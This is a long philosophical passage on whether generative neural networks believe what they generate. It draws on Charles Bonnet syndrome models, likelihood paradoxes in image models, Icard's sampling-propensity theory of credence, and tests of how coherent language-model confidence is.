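In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described the visions of his grandfather, Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate who had had cataract surgery. Lullin saw men, women, birds and buildings, and knew they weren't there. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) reviews later research on the condition, which affects people who have lost some or all of their sight but whose thinking is intact. A meta-analysis estimated that about 10% of eye patients have it. The visions look sharp even to patients whose remaining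 sight is blurred, and most are in colour. They can also activate brain areas used in ordinary seeing, such as an area specialised for faces when the patient hallucinates a face.

So these hallucinations are states of the perceptual system, with content in Hinton's sense. Lullin's state would have been accurate only if there had been men and birds in front of him, but he didn't believe there were.

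But Altieri and Battaglini report that up to 60% of patients are confused at first about whether their visions are real, particularly when a vision fits its surroundings. A strange cat on the sofa might have come in through the window, while a tiny man in a splendid costume is harder to explain, though the cat may be no more vivid. Whether the patient believes in a vision depends on what else he knows and on what happens when he tries to check, for instance by walking up to it, which can make it disappear.

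The syndrome is especially useful here because researchers have modeled it with a close relative of Hinton's network. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) used a deep Boltzmann machine, which has several layers like a deep belief net but symmetric connections throughout. They trained one version on the same 60,000 handwritten digits. To simulate blindness, they held all its pixel units at blank.

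The activity of the hidden units dropped, as one would expect. The researchers next let every unit adjust its own excitability, because real neurons seem to do something similar when their input changes. A unit that is less active than it used to be becomes easier to switch on, according to the rule

Δb = η (normal activity − current activity)

where b is the unit's bias, a constant input that it receives whatever the other units do, and η is the speed of adjustment, 0.04 for the digits. If a unit is normally on 20% of the time and now only 5%, its bias goes up by 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006 in one round of adjustment. No connection between units changes.

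To find out what the hidden layers represented, Reichert and colleagues used Hinton's method. They copied the state of a layer into a second copy of the network and made a single downward pass to the pixels. They had to double the weights in the copy to make up for the missing input from below, so the picture depends slightly on how it is decoded. The pictures were empty at first, then digits suddenly appeared, although the input was still blank. The researchers compare this delay with the hours to days that some patients report between losing their sight and having their first hallucination.

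The effect also occurred when the input was not blank. In another run, the researchers kept the same digit on the pixel units throughout. The decoded pictures matched it at first, but as the units adapted, the pictures began to show digits that were not in the input. When the researchers then strengthened the influence of the lower layers on the higher ones, as they suppose the brain chemical acetylcholine does, the pictures matched the input again.

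By Hinton's definition, the hidden layers had a digit in mind both before and after the change. Only the first digit was really there, and nothing in the network represented that difference. Reichert and colleagues mention that patients generally come to see that their visions are unreal, but they did not set out to model this. Their network has states that correspond to the visions, but none that correspond to Lullin's disbelief or to other patients' initial confusion.

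The model may be wrong about the brain. Altieri and Battaglini credit it with reproducing both the delay and the way visions stay within the damaged part of the visual field. But they think loss of input isn't enough to explain the syndrome, since most people with poor sight never have such visions. The objection to line 4 doesn't require the model to be right, because the patients are enough to show that a person can reject the rich content of their own perceptual state.

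One could still say that Lullin's visual cortex believed in the birds and the rest of his brain overruled it. A network consisting only of a visual cortex would then believe everything it generates, because it has no other part to overrule it. But if the visual cortex of a man who is certain that there are no birds can "believe" in them, "believes" means no more than "represents in the way perception does", and line 4 only repeats line 3. A patient who is taken in by a hallucinated visitor may also act on the belief, for example by offering her a chair, whereas the digit network only produces a picture of a 2.

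### Prisms and pink elephants

Since 2023 Hinton has used the same account of mental states in lectures and interviews to argue that some chatbots may already have subjective experience. In one of his examples, a man says he has the subjective experience of little pink elephants floating in front of him. Hinton thinks the man is saying that his perceptual system is misleading him, but would be accurate in a hypothetical world, like that of the 2006 paper, where the elephants were real. Most people instead take the man to be describing something in an inner theatre that only he can see.

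He then imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. When asked to point at an object straight ahead, it does so. Someone then secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, and the chatbot points off to one side. When told about the prism, it says that the object is actually straight ahead, but that it had the subjective experience that the object was off to one side. Hinton thinks that the chatbot is using the words exactly as people use them, and that there is no reason to say that people have something here that it lacks.

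The philosopher David Chalmers has long objected to accounts of this type. Even if we have explained how a system detects things, corrects its errors and reports on them, we can still ask why there should be anything it is like to be that system. A petrol gauge stuck at "full" would be accurate if the tank were full, but no one thinks it experiences a full tank. The chatbot's report is more sophisticated, but the chatbot learned to talk about experience from text that people wrote, so it might well produce the sentence whether or not it has experiences.

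Hinton's best reply follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the inner theatre. Unlike the gauge, the chatbot in the example can tell an error from a correct reading and say how things would have to be for its reading to be right. A critic who thinks something is still missing should be able to say what it is without assuming the theatre. Our evidence that other people have experiences also consists largely of what they say and do. Chalmers would answer that we each know our own experience directly, whatever we can establish about other people's. Philosophers have not settled this, and the prism example doesn't settle it either.

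Whoever is right about experience, the example still helps with the question of belief. After hearing about the prism, the chatbot has one state that would be accurate if the object were off to one side, but it also holds that the object is straight ahead. It does not believe in the hypothetical world where the first state would be accurate. The same goes for the elephants, since a man who was convinced that they were there would say "there are elephants". Hinton's later examples therefore count against his slide, because they rely on a system that can have one thing in mind, believe another, and notice the conflict.

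## What a network would be believing when it produces a sample

To believe something is to take a proposition to be true. A picture isn't a proposition, so anyone who thinks that StyleGAN believes in the red-haired girl it drew, or that a network believes in its handwritten 2, has to say which proposition the network takes to be true. A sentence such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" does state a proposition (a false one, since the capital is Canberra), but a network that produces it might believe only that people write such things.

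### Three candidates

The table tries three candidate propositions on each of these samples.

| Sample | This very item exists or is true | Items of this kind occur | This item is probable given the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | There is a girl with exactly this face | Some girls have red hair and blue-gray eyes | A new photograph would probably be exactly this one |
| Handwritten 2 | Somebody wrote exactly this 2 | People write 2s with a loop at the bottom | A new scanned digit would probably be exactly this one |
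| False sentence | Sydney is the capital of Australia | People write that Sydney is the capital | The next sentence would probably be exactly this one |

If a sample expresses the belief that the item itself exists or is true, then StyleGAN acquires a new and probably false belief each time it generates a face. People have plenty of false beliefs too, so this doesn't refute the view. A better objection is that the network's probabilities don't settle whether the girl in the image exists. That also depends on how many people there are, and the network has learned only what photographs of people look like. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 10 billion to faces close enough to hers to count as the same. The chance that somebody has that face is then 1 in 10 million in a village of 1,000 people, but about 55% in a world of 8 billion.

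A better candidate is the proposition that items of this kind occur. It is true of all three samples, and it can also be false. *Spurious samples in deep generative models* (2018) mentions earlier models that learned from digits but produced symbols that were not digits by any standard. If samples express beliefs about kinds, those models wrongly believed that people write such symbols. For sentences, however, the belief would be about what people write, not about Australia. A network could produce "Sydney is the capital of Australia" without believing anything false, because people do write such sentences.

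The proposition closest to what many networks compute is that the item is probable given the data. But a farmer can be 70% confident of rain without ever thinking about probabilities, because the confidence is about rain. Likewise, a network doesn't believe anything about probabilities just because it gives an item a high one. Networks also give very low probabilities to nearly all the images and long texts they produce, so the belief that the item is probable would almost always be false.

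### Likelihood and a biased coin

The example of a coin shows what goes wrong if we stop looking for a proposition about probability and treat an item's likelihood as the network's degree of belief in it.

Suppose a network has learned to imitate a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten, and each sample is a record of 100 tosses. The record with 100 heads has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 in 100,000. Any particular record with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 7.6 in 10¹⁵. The all-heads record is the most probable of all, and is therefore about 3.5 billion times as probable as any one of the records with 90 heads.

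Yet the network almost never produces the all-heads record. That record appears about once in 38,000 records on average, whereas 13% of records have exactly 90 heads. Only one possible record has 100 heads, but about 17 trillion have exactly 90, and each of those has a probability of 7.6 in 10¹⁵, which gives a total of 13%.

Nearly all samples fall in a region that statisticians call the typical set. In a passage quoted in *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020), Bob Carpenter describes it roughly as a middle band of log density, which excludes both the most and the least probable items. For the coin, 94% of the samples have 85 to 95 heads, and the all-heads record lies well outside this range.

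If likelihood were belief, the network would believe most strongly in a record it practically never produces, and its samples would be a poor guide to its beliefs. With a coin biased toward heads, all heads is still the best bet for one exact record of 100 flips. A record's likelihood can be a good credence that the next record will be exactly that one. It doesn't measure how realistic the record is, since 100 heads in a row would make most people suspect they had the wrong coin.

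### The threshold for belief

Many philosophers connect credence with outright belief through the Lockean thesis, named after John Locke. As Douven puts it in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, it is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is rational to believe it to a degree above some threshold close to but below 1.

Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.9. Before the coin network produces a record, its credence that the record will be any particular one is at most 2.7 in 100,000. Its credence that the record will not be that one is therefore above 0.9999, so it disbelieves every possible record, including the one it then produces. Images have far more possible values than 100 coin tosses, so an image model would disbelieve nearly every sample it makes.

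This is the lottery paradox with 2¹⁰⁰ tickets. Douven describes it as a conflict between the Lockean thesis and two other principles: that if it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe both together, and that it is not rational to believe a contradiction. When the network combines its beliefs about the individual records, it believes that no record will come up, although it is certain that one will.

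If we consider kinds of record instead of single records, we no longer get the odd result that the network disbelieves its own samples. The probability that the next record will have between 85 and 95 heads is 94%, which is above the threshold, so the network believes it will produce a record of that kind and usually does. Similarly, a face model may give almost no probability to one exact picture of a girl but a high probability to a picture with two eyes above a nose.

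But the kinds must not be too narrow. Even the most common number of heads, 90, comes up only 13% of the time. If we lower the threshold to 0.85, the network believes of each possible number, including 90, that it won't come up. It also believes that the number will be between 85 and 95, and these beliefs can't all be true. Pearl dealt with a similar problem by deciding beforehand which distinctions matter, and that works here too. Someone who cares only whether the record has between 85 and 95 heads can apply the threshold without contradiction.

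The distribution doesn't determine which kinds to use. A face model assigns a probability to pictures of people with glasses, but also to pictures with an even number of dark pixels. For the network to have beliefs about people with glasses, something besides its distribution has to pick out that kind.

### House numbers, blank images and cartoons

Researchers ran into the coin problem when they tried to use likelihood to detect unfamiliar images. They expected a network to give its training data a higher likelihood than anything else. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this with Glow, a network that can compute the exact density of an image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. Then they gave it pictures of house numbers.

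They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of colour values in the image. A lower figure means the image is more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. The network typically gave a picture of a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher than it gave a photograph of the kind it was trained on.

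Two other types of network, including a variational autoencoder, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow networks did not change the result. Images of a single colour scored even better, at 0.589. If likelihood were belief, a network trained only on photographs of animals and vehicles would believe most strongly in images of a single colour.

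Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that house-number pictures have about the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less around them. They found that, as this would predict, shifting the pixels of any picture towards grey raised its likelihood. In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that the photographs lie in the network's typical set, which need not be where its density is highest.

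Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that such networks never generate house numbers because a region's probability is roughly its density times its volume. Suppose a model spreads a density of 0.999 over an interval of length 1, and puts a density of 1,000 on a separate interval one millionth as long. A point in the short interval has about a thousand times the density, but only one sample in a thousand falls there. Simple images such as house numbers vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they can occupy a tiny volume. In the coin example, the number of records plays the role of volume.

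This explains how images can have a high density and yet not appear among the samples. It is less clear why networks give simple images a high density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added faint noise to the house-number pictures, which raised the variance of the pixels only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below the photographs' 0.06262. The likelihoods of the noisy pictures nevertheless fell below those of the photographs, which the variance explanation can't account for.

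Lu and colleagues also trained networks on a single CIFAR-10 image, the one to which a fully trained network had given the lowest density. An image version of GPT still ranked the test images by density almost as it did after training on the whole collection, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13. But when a network's ranking stays nearly the same after training on just one image, that ranking can't mainly reflect what the network learned about the world from its data.

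Diffusion models also assign higher likelihood to images with less detail. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) changed the sampling program to search for images of very high density. Depending on how early in the denoising process they made the change, the program returned blank images, blurred photographs or cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with how much the PNG format could compress the image. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias in another recent type of image generator. An image's likelihood therefore depends heavily on how little detail it contains, but a sharper photograph of a girl doesn't make a network less confident that she exists.

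### When samples and likelihoods disagree

Hinton proposed looking at a network's samples to find out what it believes in. Looking at its likelihoods can give the opposite answer, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) show in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*. A program that stores a large number of photographs and returns one at random has excellent samples, but it gives photographs outside its store a very poor likelihood. For the reverse case, they combine a good image model p with a program q that produces only random static:

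0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Ninety-nine in a hundred of the combined model's samples are static. But the likelihood it gives a real photograph is lower than the good model's by a factor of at most 100, or 4.61 in natural log units. Models of CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands of these units, so the loss hardly matters. If we judge the combined model's beliefs by its likelihoods, it believes in photographs about as much as the good model does, although we would conclude that it believes in static if we judged by its samples.

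The combined model behaves differently if we give it the top half of a photograph of a dog and ask for the rest. Static would almost never look like half a dog, so the model infers that the picture came from p. If the half-picture is a million times as probable under p as under q, the good model gets a weight of 10⁶/(10⁶ + 99), or about 0.9999, and the completion is very likely to be sensible. We would not think a person had nonsensical beliefs if they mumbled nonsense when left alone but gave good answers when shown a picture. So what a network produces in response to evidence seems a better guide to its beliefs than what it produces unprompted.

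GANs don't compute likelihoods, so if we equate belief with likelihood, we can't measure how strongly StyleGAN believes in the red-haired girl. But we can have it generate 10,000 faces and count how many have glasses. A GAN could therefore at least have beliefs about kinds of faces, such as how common glasses are.

The number of items missing from a network's samples depends on how engineers train it. Theis and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data that formed separate clusters. Maximum likelihood gave a broad curve that covered all the clusters and the empty space between them. When they used the measure that GANs approximately optimise, the curve fitted one cluster and missed the rest. If an item's absence from the samples showed that the model believed no such items existed, changing the training measure would have given the model that belief without any change in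 the data.

### Probable sentences and true sentences

Credences have to follow rules that the probabilities of strings of words don't, so the likelihood a language model assigns to a text isn't simply the model's confidence in what the text states.

A person's credences in a claim and in its denial should add up to 1. A model's probabilities of writing "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" add up to nearly 0, because it could write an enormous number of other things. A person should also be equally confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Australia's capital is Canberra, but a model will usually give these two strings different probabilities.

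Adding "or Sydney" to "the capital is Canberra" can't make the claim less credible, but it also can't make the string more probable, because each added word multiplies the string's probability by a number no greater than 1.

The underlying difficulty is that people don't write down everything they believe, or believe everything they write. Let c be the credence that a certain sentence is true. Suppose people write it with frequency w₁ if it is true and w₀ if it is false. The probability that a given text will be this sentence is then

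c × w₁ + (1 − c) × w₀

Suppose people would repeat the myth that humans use only 10% of their brains just as often if it were true. Then w₁ and w₀ are the same number w, and the formula reduces to w, so the probability of the sentence doesn't depend on the credence c. If people write the myth once in a million texts and "A teapot is smaller than Belgium" once in 10 billion, a perfect model of their writing would give the myth 10,000 times the probability of the true sentence about the teapot.

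The most probable strings are not good candidates for what a network believes either. Lu and colleagues remark that these strings tend to be repetitive or have little meaning. They are like a run of all heads from a coin biased towards heads, which is the most probable single sequence but not a typical one.

Some of these problems shrink if we fix a question and compare only the answers. After "The capital of Australia is", we can compare the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" directly, and it no longer matters that people rarely write about teapots. But the probabilities still describe how the text is likely to continue, and a common mistake can be a likely continuation. Treating the frequencies of sampled answers as credences therefore requires a further assumption.

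### Depth in generated pictures

A language model's samples contain words for things like cities, but an image model outputs a grid of numbers. To have beliefs about people or furniture, an image model would presumably have to represent more than pixels.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg looked for such representations in Stable Diffusion, the generator that copied the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. They chose an early version trained on images without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures with it and removed unsuitable ones, such as distorted images and comic art, which left 617. One program then marked the main object in each finished picture, and another estimated which parts of the scene were near and which were far.

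Chen and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple programs, to predict these labels from the activity inside the generator. They used 246 pictures for training and 371 for testing. They scored the predicted outline of the main object by doubling the area it shared with the labelled outline and dividing by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. At the last of 15 denoising steps, the average score was 0.85. For a generator with random weights, the best score was 0.30. The error in predicted depth was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the random generator.

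The information was there early. At the second step, when a person would see little but noise, a probe could already outline the main object. By the fifth step, the predicted depths showed the layout of a hotel room. The program that had supplied the depth labels couldn't recover that layout from the unfinished pictures until the eleventh step.

A probe may find information that the generator never uses, so the researchers also intervened. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. During the first five steps, they adjusted the generator's internal activity until the probe detected the object in its new place, while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. Then they let the generator finish. The median overlap between the main object and the shifted outline was 0.69 in the new pictures, compared with 0.46 in the originals. Shifting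 the depth map also changed the pictures in the intended direction.

Neither moving an outline sideways nor sliding a whole depth map requires any notion of depth. In a smaller but more revealing experiment, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and gradually moved it further away. In some of the pictures, the generator drew the distant object out of focus, as a camera might, although the depth map contained no blur. The object also got smaller, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had shrunk it in the map. They made these depth maps by hand and did not measure the effect across the whole set of pictures.

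On balance, the results support the view that Stable Diffusion represents how a scene is arranged and uses that representation to make the picture. That makes spatial beliefs less far-fetched than they would be for a network that represented only pixel colours. But the scene is one the generator is about to draw, so the representation may be more like a stage designer's floor plan. Such a plan shows what stands in front of what, and carpenters follow it, but nobody takes it as a report about a real room.

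### Physics in generated videos

Video models can make mistakes that a still image can't show, such as letting a ball pass through a table. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a test that gives a model the beginning of a film of a real experiment and compares the model's continuation with what really happened. The experiments involve fluids, optics, solid objects, magnetism and heat. The paper concludes that models may be able to learn some physical principles just by watching, but that considerable difficulties remain.

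Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified*, refining 57.6% of its samples and improving more than a third of its prompts. When they compared six models on the old and new versions, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.46 (Kendall's τ), which means that about four of the 15 pairs of models changed order. A small lead on the original test is therefore weak evidence that one model grasps physics better than another.

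If a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll either way, a model that assigns the correct probabilities will still produce a film of the wrong outcome half the time, as with a coin toss. When an experiment can have several outcomes, a single continuation therefore reveals little about the probabilities the model assigns. Estimating them requires generating many continuations and counting how often each outcome occurs.

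It is easier to say what a network would be believing if it continues a film. StyleGAN's picture of the girl isn't about anyone in particular, but if a model continues a film of a real ball rolling towards a real table, we can take the continuation as a prediction about that ball, true or false of one event. The opening frames give the continuation the connection to the world that the generated face lacked, so we can return to the idea that a network believes in the very item it produces.

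However, the same model can continue an animated cartoon. If the opening frames show a coyote running off a cliff, a good continuation may have him hang in the air until he looks down. A model that draws this has learned how cartoons go, and it would be wrong to conclude that it has a false belief about gravity.

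## Whether sampling frequencies are degrees of belief

Suppose a video model continues a film of a ball on a ridge 100 times, and the ball rolls left in 70 of the continuations. One might say that the model is 70% confident that the ball will roll left. This treats how often the model tends to produce an outcome (its sampling propensity) as its degree of belief in that outcome (its credence). The philosopher Thomas Icard similarly argues in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* that a person's credence in an event is roughly how often the person's internal model of the world would produce that event if it ran many times. If he is right about people, generative networks may have credences for the same reason.

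### A machine that imagines rooms

Philosophers have usually explained credence, or degree of belief, through behaviour. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey described it as the extent to which we are prepared to act on a belief, and philosophers often use bets to make this precise. Someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain, for example, if she considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Icard thinks such accounts may work for a doctor choosing a treatment. But the visual system also deals with uncertainty when it estimates distance, and it has no preferences among bets. Icard therefore replaces Ramsey's propensity to act with an internal propensity to sample.

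He looks for a psychological state that reflects how plausible things look from the person's point of view, responds to evidence, and combines with the person's desires to guide action. He counts any state that meets these conditions as one useful kind of subjective probability. He argues that some sampling propensities meet them, rather than defining credence as sampling.

His main example is a small Boltzmann machine with units for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. A unit is on if the imagined room contains that object. When the machine runs freely, 30% of its rooms have a stove. If we clamp the sink on, the figure rises to 56%. With a window and a lamp clamped on, 81% of the rooms have a chair, but with a stove and a sink only 24% do. These are sensible expectations about rooms, although the machine stores only ten weights, one for each pair of objects, and none of the percentages.

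The example answers the philosopher Gilbert Harman's objection that someone who reasons with probabilities seems to need one for every proposition given every possible piece of evidence, which is more than any mind could store. Even five objects give 80 conditional probabilities by Icard's count, and with 40 objects there are more than a trillion possible rooms. A generative model can approximate any of these probabilities when needed by running with the evidence held fixed. Icard's view also explains why nobody can say whether their credence that a room has a chair is 0.81 or 0.81001. On his view, the propensity has an exact value, but people can't observe it in themselves, just as they can't see the exact bias of a coin.

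The mind uses such a model by drawing a few samples and going with the majority. A person wondering whether a room with a stove also has a sink might imagine three rooms with stoves and say yes if at least two have sinks. When the stakes of the possible actions differ, the person compares how well each action would turn out across the imagined cases.

Imagining one room with a stove therefore doesn't mean believing that the room exists, or even that stoves are likely. If Icard's account applies to networks, Hinton's advice to look at samples is sound only when there are many of them, and together they reveal a credence about how things usually are.

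### Evidence from guesses and from ferrets

Suppose people see event A on 70% of trials and event B on the rest, and then predict the next event. Often about 70% of them predict A and 30% predict B, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. We would see the same pattern if each person drew one sample from an accurate internal model and reported it. Matching is less accurate than always predicting A, which would be right 70% of the time rather than 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

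Edward Vul and colleagues argued that deciding from so few samples can make sense. In this example, following the majority of three samples instead of a single sample raises accuracy only from 58% to 61%, so someone with many decisions to make may do better by deciding quickly. Icard reports that Vul's group also compared experiments from several decades and found that people behaved as if they drew more samples when more was at stake.

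Group results like these could also arise if 70% of people always said A and the others always said B, with no sampling inside anyone. To rule this out, researchers need several answers from the same person. Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities and later asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than the guesses were individually, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later than when it came on the same day. This fits the idea that each guess is a separate draw, and that the draws become more independent as people forget their first guess.

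Sampling may also explain anchoring bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. When the wheel showed 10, the median answer was 25%, and when it showed 65, the median was 45%. A Boltzmann machine behaves similarly if it runs too briefly, because its state stays close to where it started.

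In 2020 the psychologists Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater proposed a theory, the Bayesian sampler, of how people turn mental samples into stated probabilities. If an event occurs in S of N samples, the person states

(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is a positive number that pulls the estimate towards one half. With β = 1, a person who imagines four days without rain puts the chance of rain at 1/6 instead of zero, which is sensible after only four samples.

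The correction can make people's stated probabilities contradict each other even though the samples come from a single consistent model. Suppose the internal model produces an event 10% of the time, and the event together with a further detail 8% of the time. With four samples, the average estimate for the event is (0.4 + 1)/6, or 0.23. If the more detailed event is harder to imagine and the person draws only two samples of it, the average estimate is (0.16 + 1)/4, or 0.29. The person then judges the more detailed event to be more probable, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. On this theory, the person's credences are consistent and only the reports are wrong. However, a researcher can explain away many awkward answers by adjusting the number of samples, and Icard concedes that the choice among sampling methods gives modellers a lot of freedom.

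The evidence from the brain comes from a 2011 study by Pietro Berkes and colleagues. In any consistent probabilistic model, the following holds:

Σ P(activity | scene) × P(scene) = P(activity)

The average of the model's responses over all the scenes it meets is its prior, the distribution it has before any input. A well-trained Boltzmann machine has this property because its training compares activity driven by data with activity when the machine runs freely. Berkes and colleagues looked for the same property in the visual cortex of awake ferrets of different ages. As they predicted, activity in darkness increasingly resembled the average activity evoked by natural scenes as the animals grew older. Activity evoked by artificial patterns did not show the same match.

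So the ferrets' visual cortex seems to adapt to what the animals usually see, and its activity in the dark may consist of samples from the resulting expectations. Icard's account also requires that the ferrets use these samples to make decisions, which the recordings don't show.

### Samples that nobody believes

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 against explaining credence in terms of bets or preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent to everything that might happen. He has no preference between bets, but he can still think rain is likely. Betting can also change the opinion it is supposed to measure, as when a runner who has just bet on herself trains harder and becomes more confident. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that credence should be a basic concept, which we use to explain behaviour but don't define in terms of something else.

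The monk is less of a problem for Icard's view, because he could still imagine rain in most of his mental forecasts. But we can challenge the view with the same method, by looking for credences without sampling and sampling without credences. Icard himself gives examples of both. He is confident that P and NP, two classes of computational problem, are different. His reasons are expert opinion and mathematical evidence, not that he can imagine more scenarios in which they differ.

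He also describes a die with five red faces and one green. Anyone who understands it has a credence of 5/6 in red, but if asked once for a guess will certainly say red. A person who drew one sample would say green one time in six. With a majority of three samples, it would still be 16 times in 216, or about 7%. (Icard gives 1 in 54, which is too low.)

Conversely, someone might keep imagining that a snake on the path is about to recite Shakespeare's sonnets without expecting it to. A more realistic problem is that people seem to imagine disasters far more often than disasters occur. Falk Lieder and colleagues suggest that this is useful. They estimate that a driver deciding whether to text would need 700 million samples at the true frequency to have an even chance of thinking of a disaster, but that one sample would almost always be enough if sampling were weighted towards extreme outcomes.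 If credence is the same thing as sampling frequency, it is unclear what the disasters are overweighted relative to. Icard suggests that these frequencies may be the person's credences, since people do back away from snakes that are probably harmless. That is hard to accept for the driver, because someone who thinks of a crash nearly every time he reaches for his phone doesn't expect to crash on nearly every trip.

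It therefore seems best to treat Icard's view as a hypothesis about some everyday judgments, which is mostly how he presents it. A sampling frequency counts as a credence if it responds to evidence and guides action in the right way, but the frequency alone isn't enough. Suppose 15% of the faces StyleGAN generates wear glasses. This figure reflects what StyleGAN learned from photographs, but it does little else that a credence does, because StyleGAN receives no evidence about any particular person and has no decision to make. Language models are a better test because they answer questions.

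### Sixteen answers to one question

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) distinguish a model's credence that y is the correct answer to a question x, written c(x, y), from the probability that a response sampled from the model gives that answer, written g(x, y). Answers that are worded differently but have the same meaning count as one answer. Sampling faithfulness is the assumption that g(x, y) = c(x, y) for every question and answer, at whatever temperature the researchers use. Matta and colleagues point out that many methods for measuring a model's uncertainty depend on this assumption, usually without stating it.

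Suppose we ask a model 16 times for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra 12 times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The estimate of g for Canberra is 12/16, or 0.75, though with so few samples the true g could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. If sampling faithfulness holds, the model's credence that Canberra is the capital is also about 0.75.

One objection is that the answers vary because of the sampling program, not because the network is in doubt about Australia's capital. If the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 75% and "Sydney" 25%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises Canberra's share of the answers to 90%. The user can therefore change the sampling frequencies without giving the model any information about Australia. StyleGAN has a similar setting, truncation, which moves the latent values closer to their average and so produces fewer unusual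 faces.

A defender can reply that a temperature of 1 is special because the program then samples from the network's own probabilities. The brain also needs a source of randomness, perhaps the noisy firing of neurons, and that noise isn't doubt about furniture or rain either. In both cases the noise selects an outcome, but the weights or connections determine the odds. This seems a good reply for a single network at a fixed temperature. But the defender then has to justify the choice of temperature, and Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5.

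The other objection is that answers can vary because several of them are correct. A model asked to name a US state might answer Texas 20% of the time and Ohio 5% of the time, but this wouldn't mean it is only 20% confident that Texas is a state. The definition of c avoids this case by assuming that each question has exactly one correct answer. That assumption excludes most of what people use generative models for, including stories, pictures and advice, where variety needn't indicate uncertainty.

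Uncertainty also needn't produce variety, as the painted die shows. If a model's credence in Canberra is 0.75 and it wants to be right as often as possible, it should answer Canberra every time. Matta and colleagues themselves describe a rational agent as one that gives its most probable answer. Such an agent would violate sampling faithfulness whenever it was uncertain, because its frequency g for that answer would be 1 while its credence c was below 1. Training that rewards correct answers pushes models toward always giving their most probable answer.

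### Calibration and coherence

Researchers usually evaluate a model's confidence by its calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. Matta and colleagues show that calibration, though it seems desirable in credences, requires very little. If a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, a program that assigns 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated on that set. The program would also assign 0.6 to both Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. And if the model gets 90% of the geography questions right and 30% of an equal number of sports questions, 0.6 is much too low for geography and much too high for sports.

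Calibration is about how well credences match the facts, whereas coherence is about whether they are consistent with each other. Credences in rival answers shouldn't add up to more than 1, and a claim shouldn't get more credence than something it implies. A person can be coherent but badly calibrated, for instance by being 99% sure that the Earth is flat and 1% sure that it isn't.

To test coherence, Matta and colleagues used two-step questions from a collection called MuSiQue. An example in this style is "In which country was the author of *The Jungle Book* born?" Answering it takes two facts, that Rudyard Kipling wrote the book and that he was born in India. If the question already names Kipling, it should be easier, so the model should be at least as confident. Matta and colleagues call this entailment monotonicity. They sampled each question 16 times from Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning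 model, and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. In 31% of cases the model was more confident about the harder question. Five other models, tested on smaller sets, had rates between 14% and 40%. (An appendix describes the easier question as the first step of the harder one, not the second, so the exact pairing is unclear.)

The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. If the true share is 0.75 for both questions, 16 samples of each will put the harder question ahead by chance about 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues respond to worries about noise by pointing out that a different inconsistency, between rewordings of a question, grew when they increased the samples from 4 to 16. They also describe many of the drops in confidence as substantial. But they don't report how many of the MuSiQue violations would remain with more samples.

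The logic also has a problem. Suppose someone wrongly believes that Lewis Carroll wrote *The Jungle Book*. She may be 95% sure that its author was born in England. If we tell her that the author was Kipling, she may be only 60% sure where he was born. She fails the test, but her credences are coherent, because the new information removed her reason for being confident.

Matta and colleagues acknowledge that even a real violation has two possible explanations. The model's credences may be incoherent, or they may be coherent but differ from its sampling frequencies. Either way, the frequencies can't be coherent credences.

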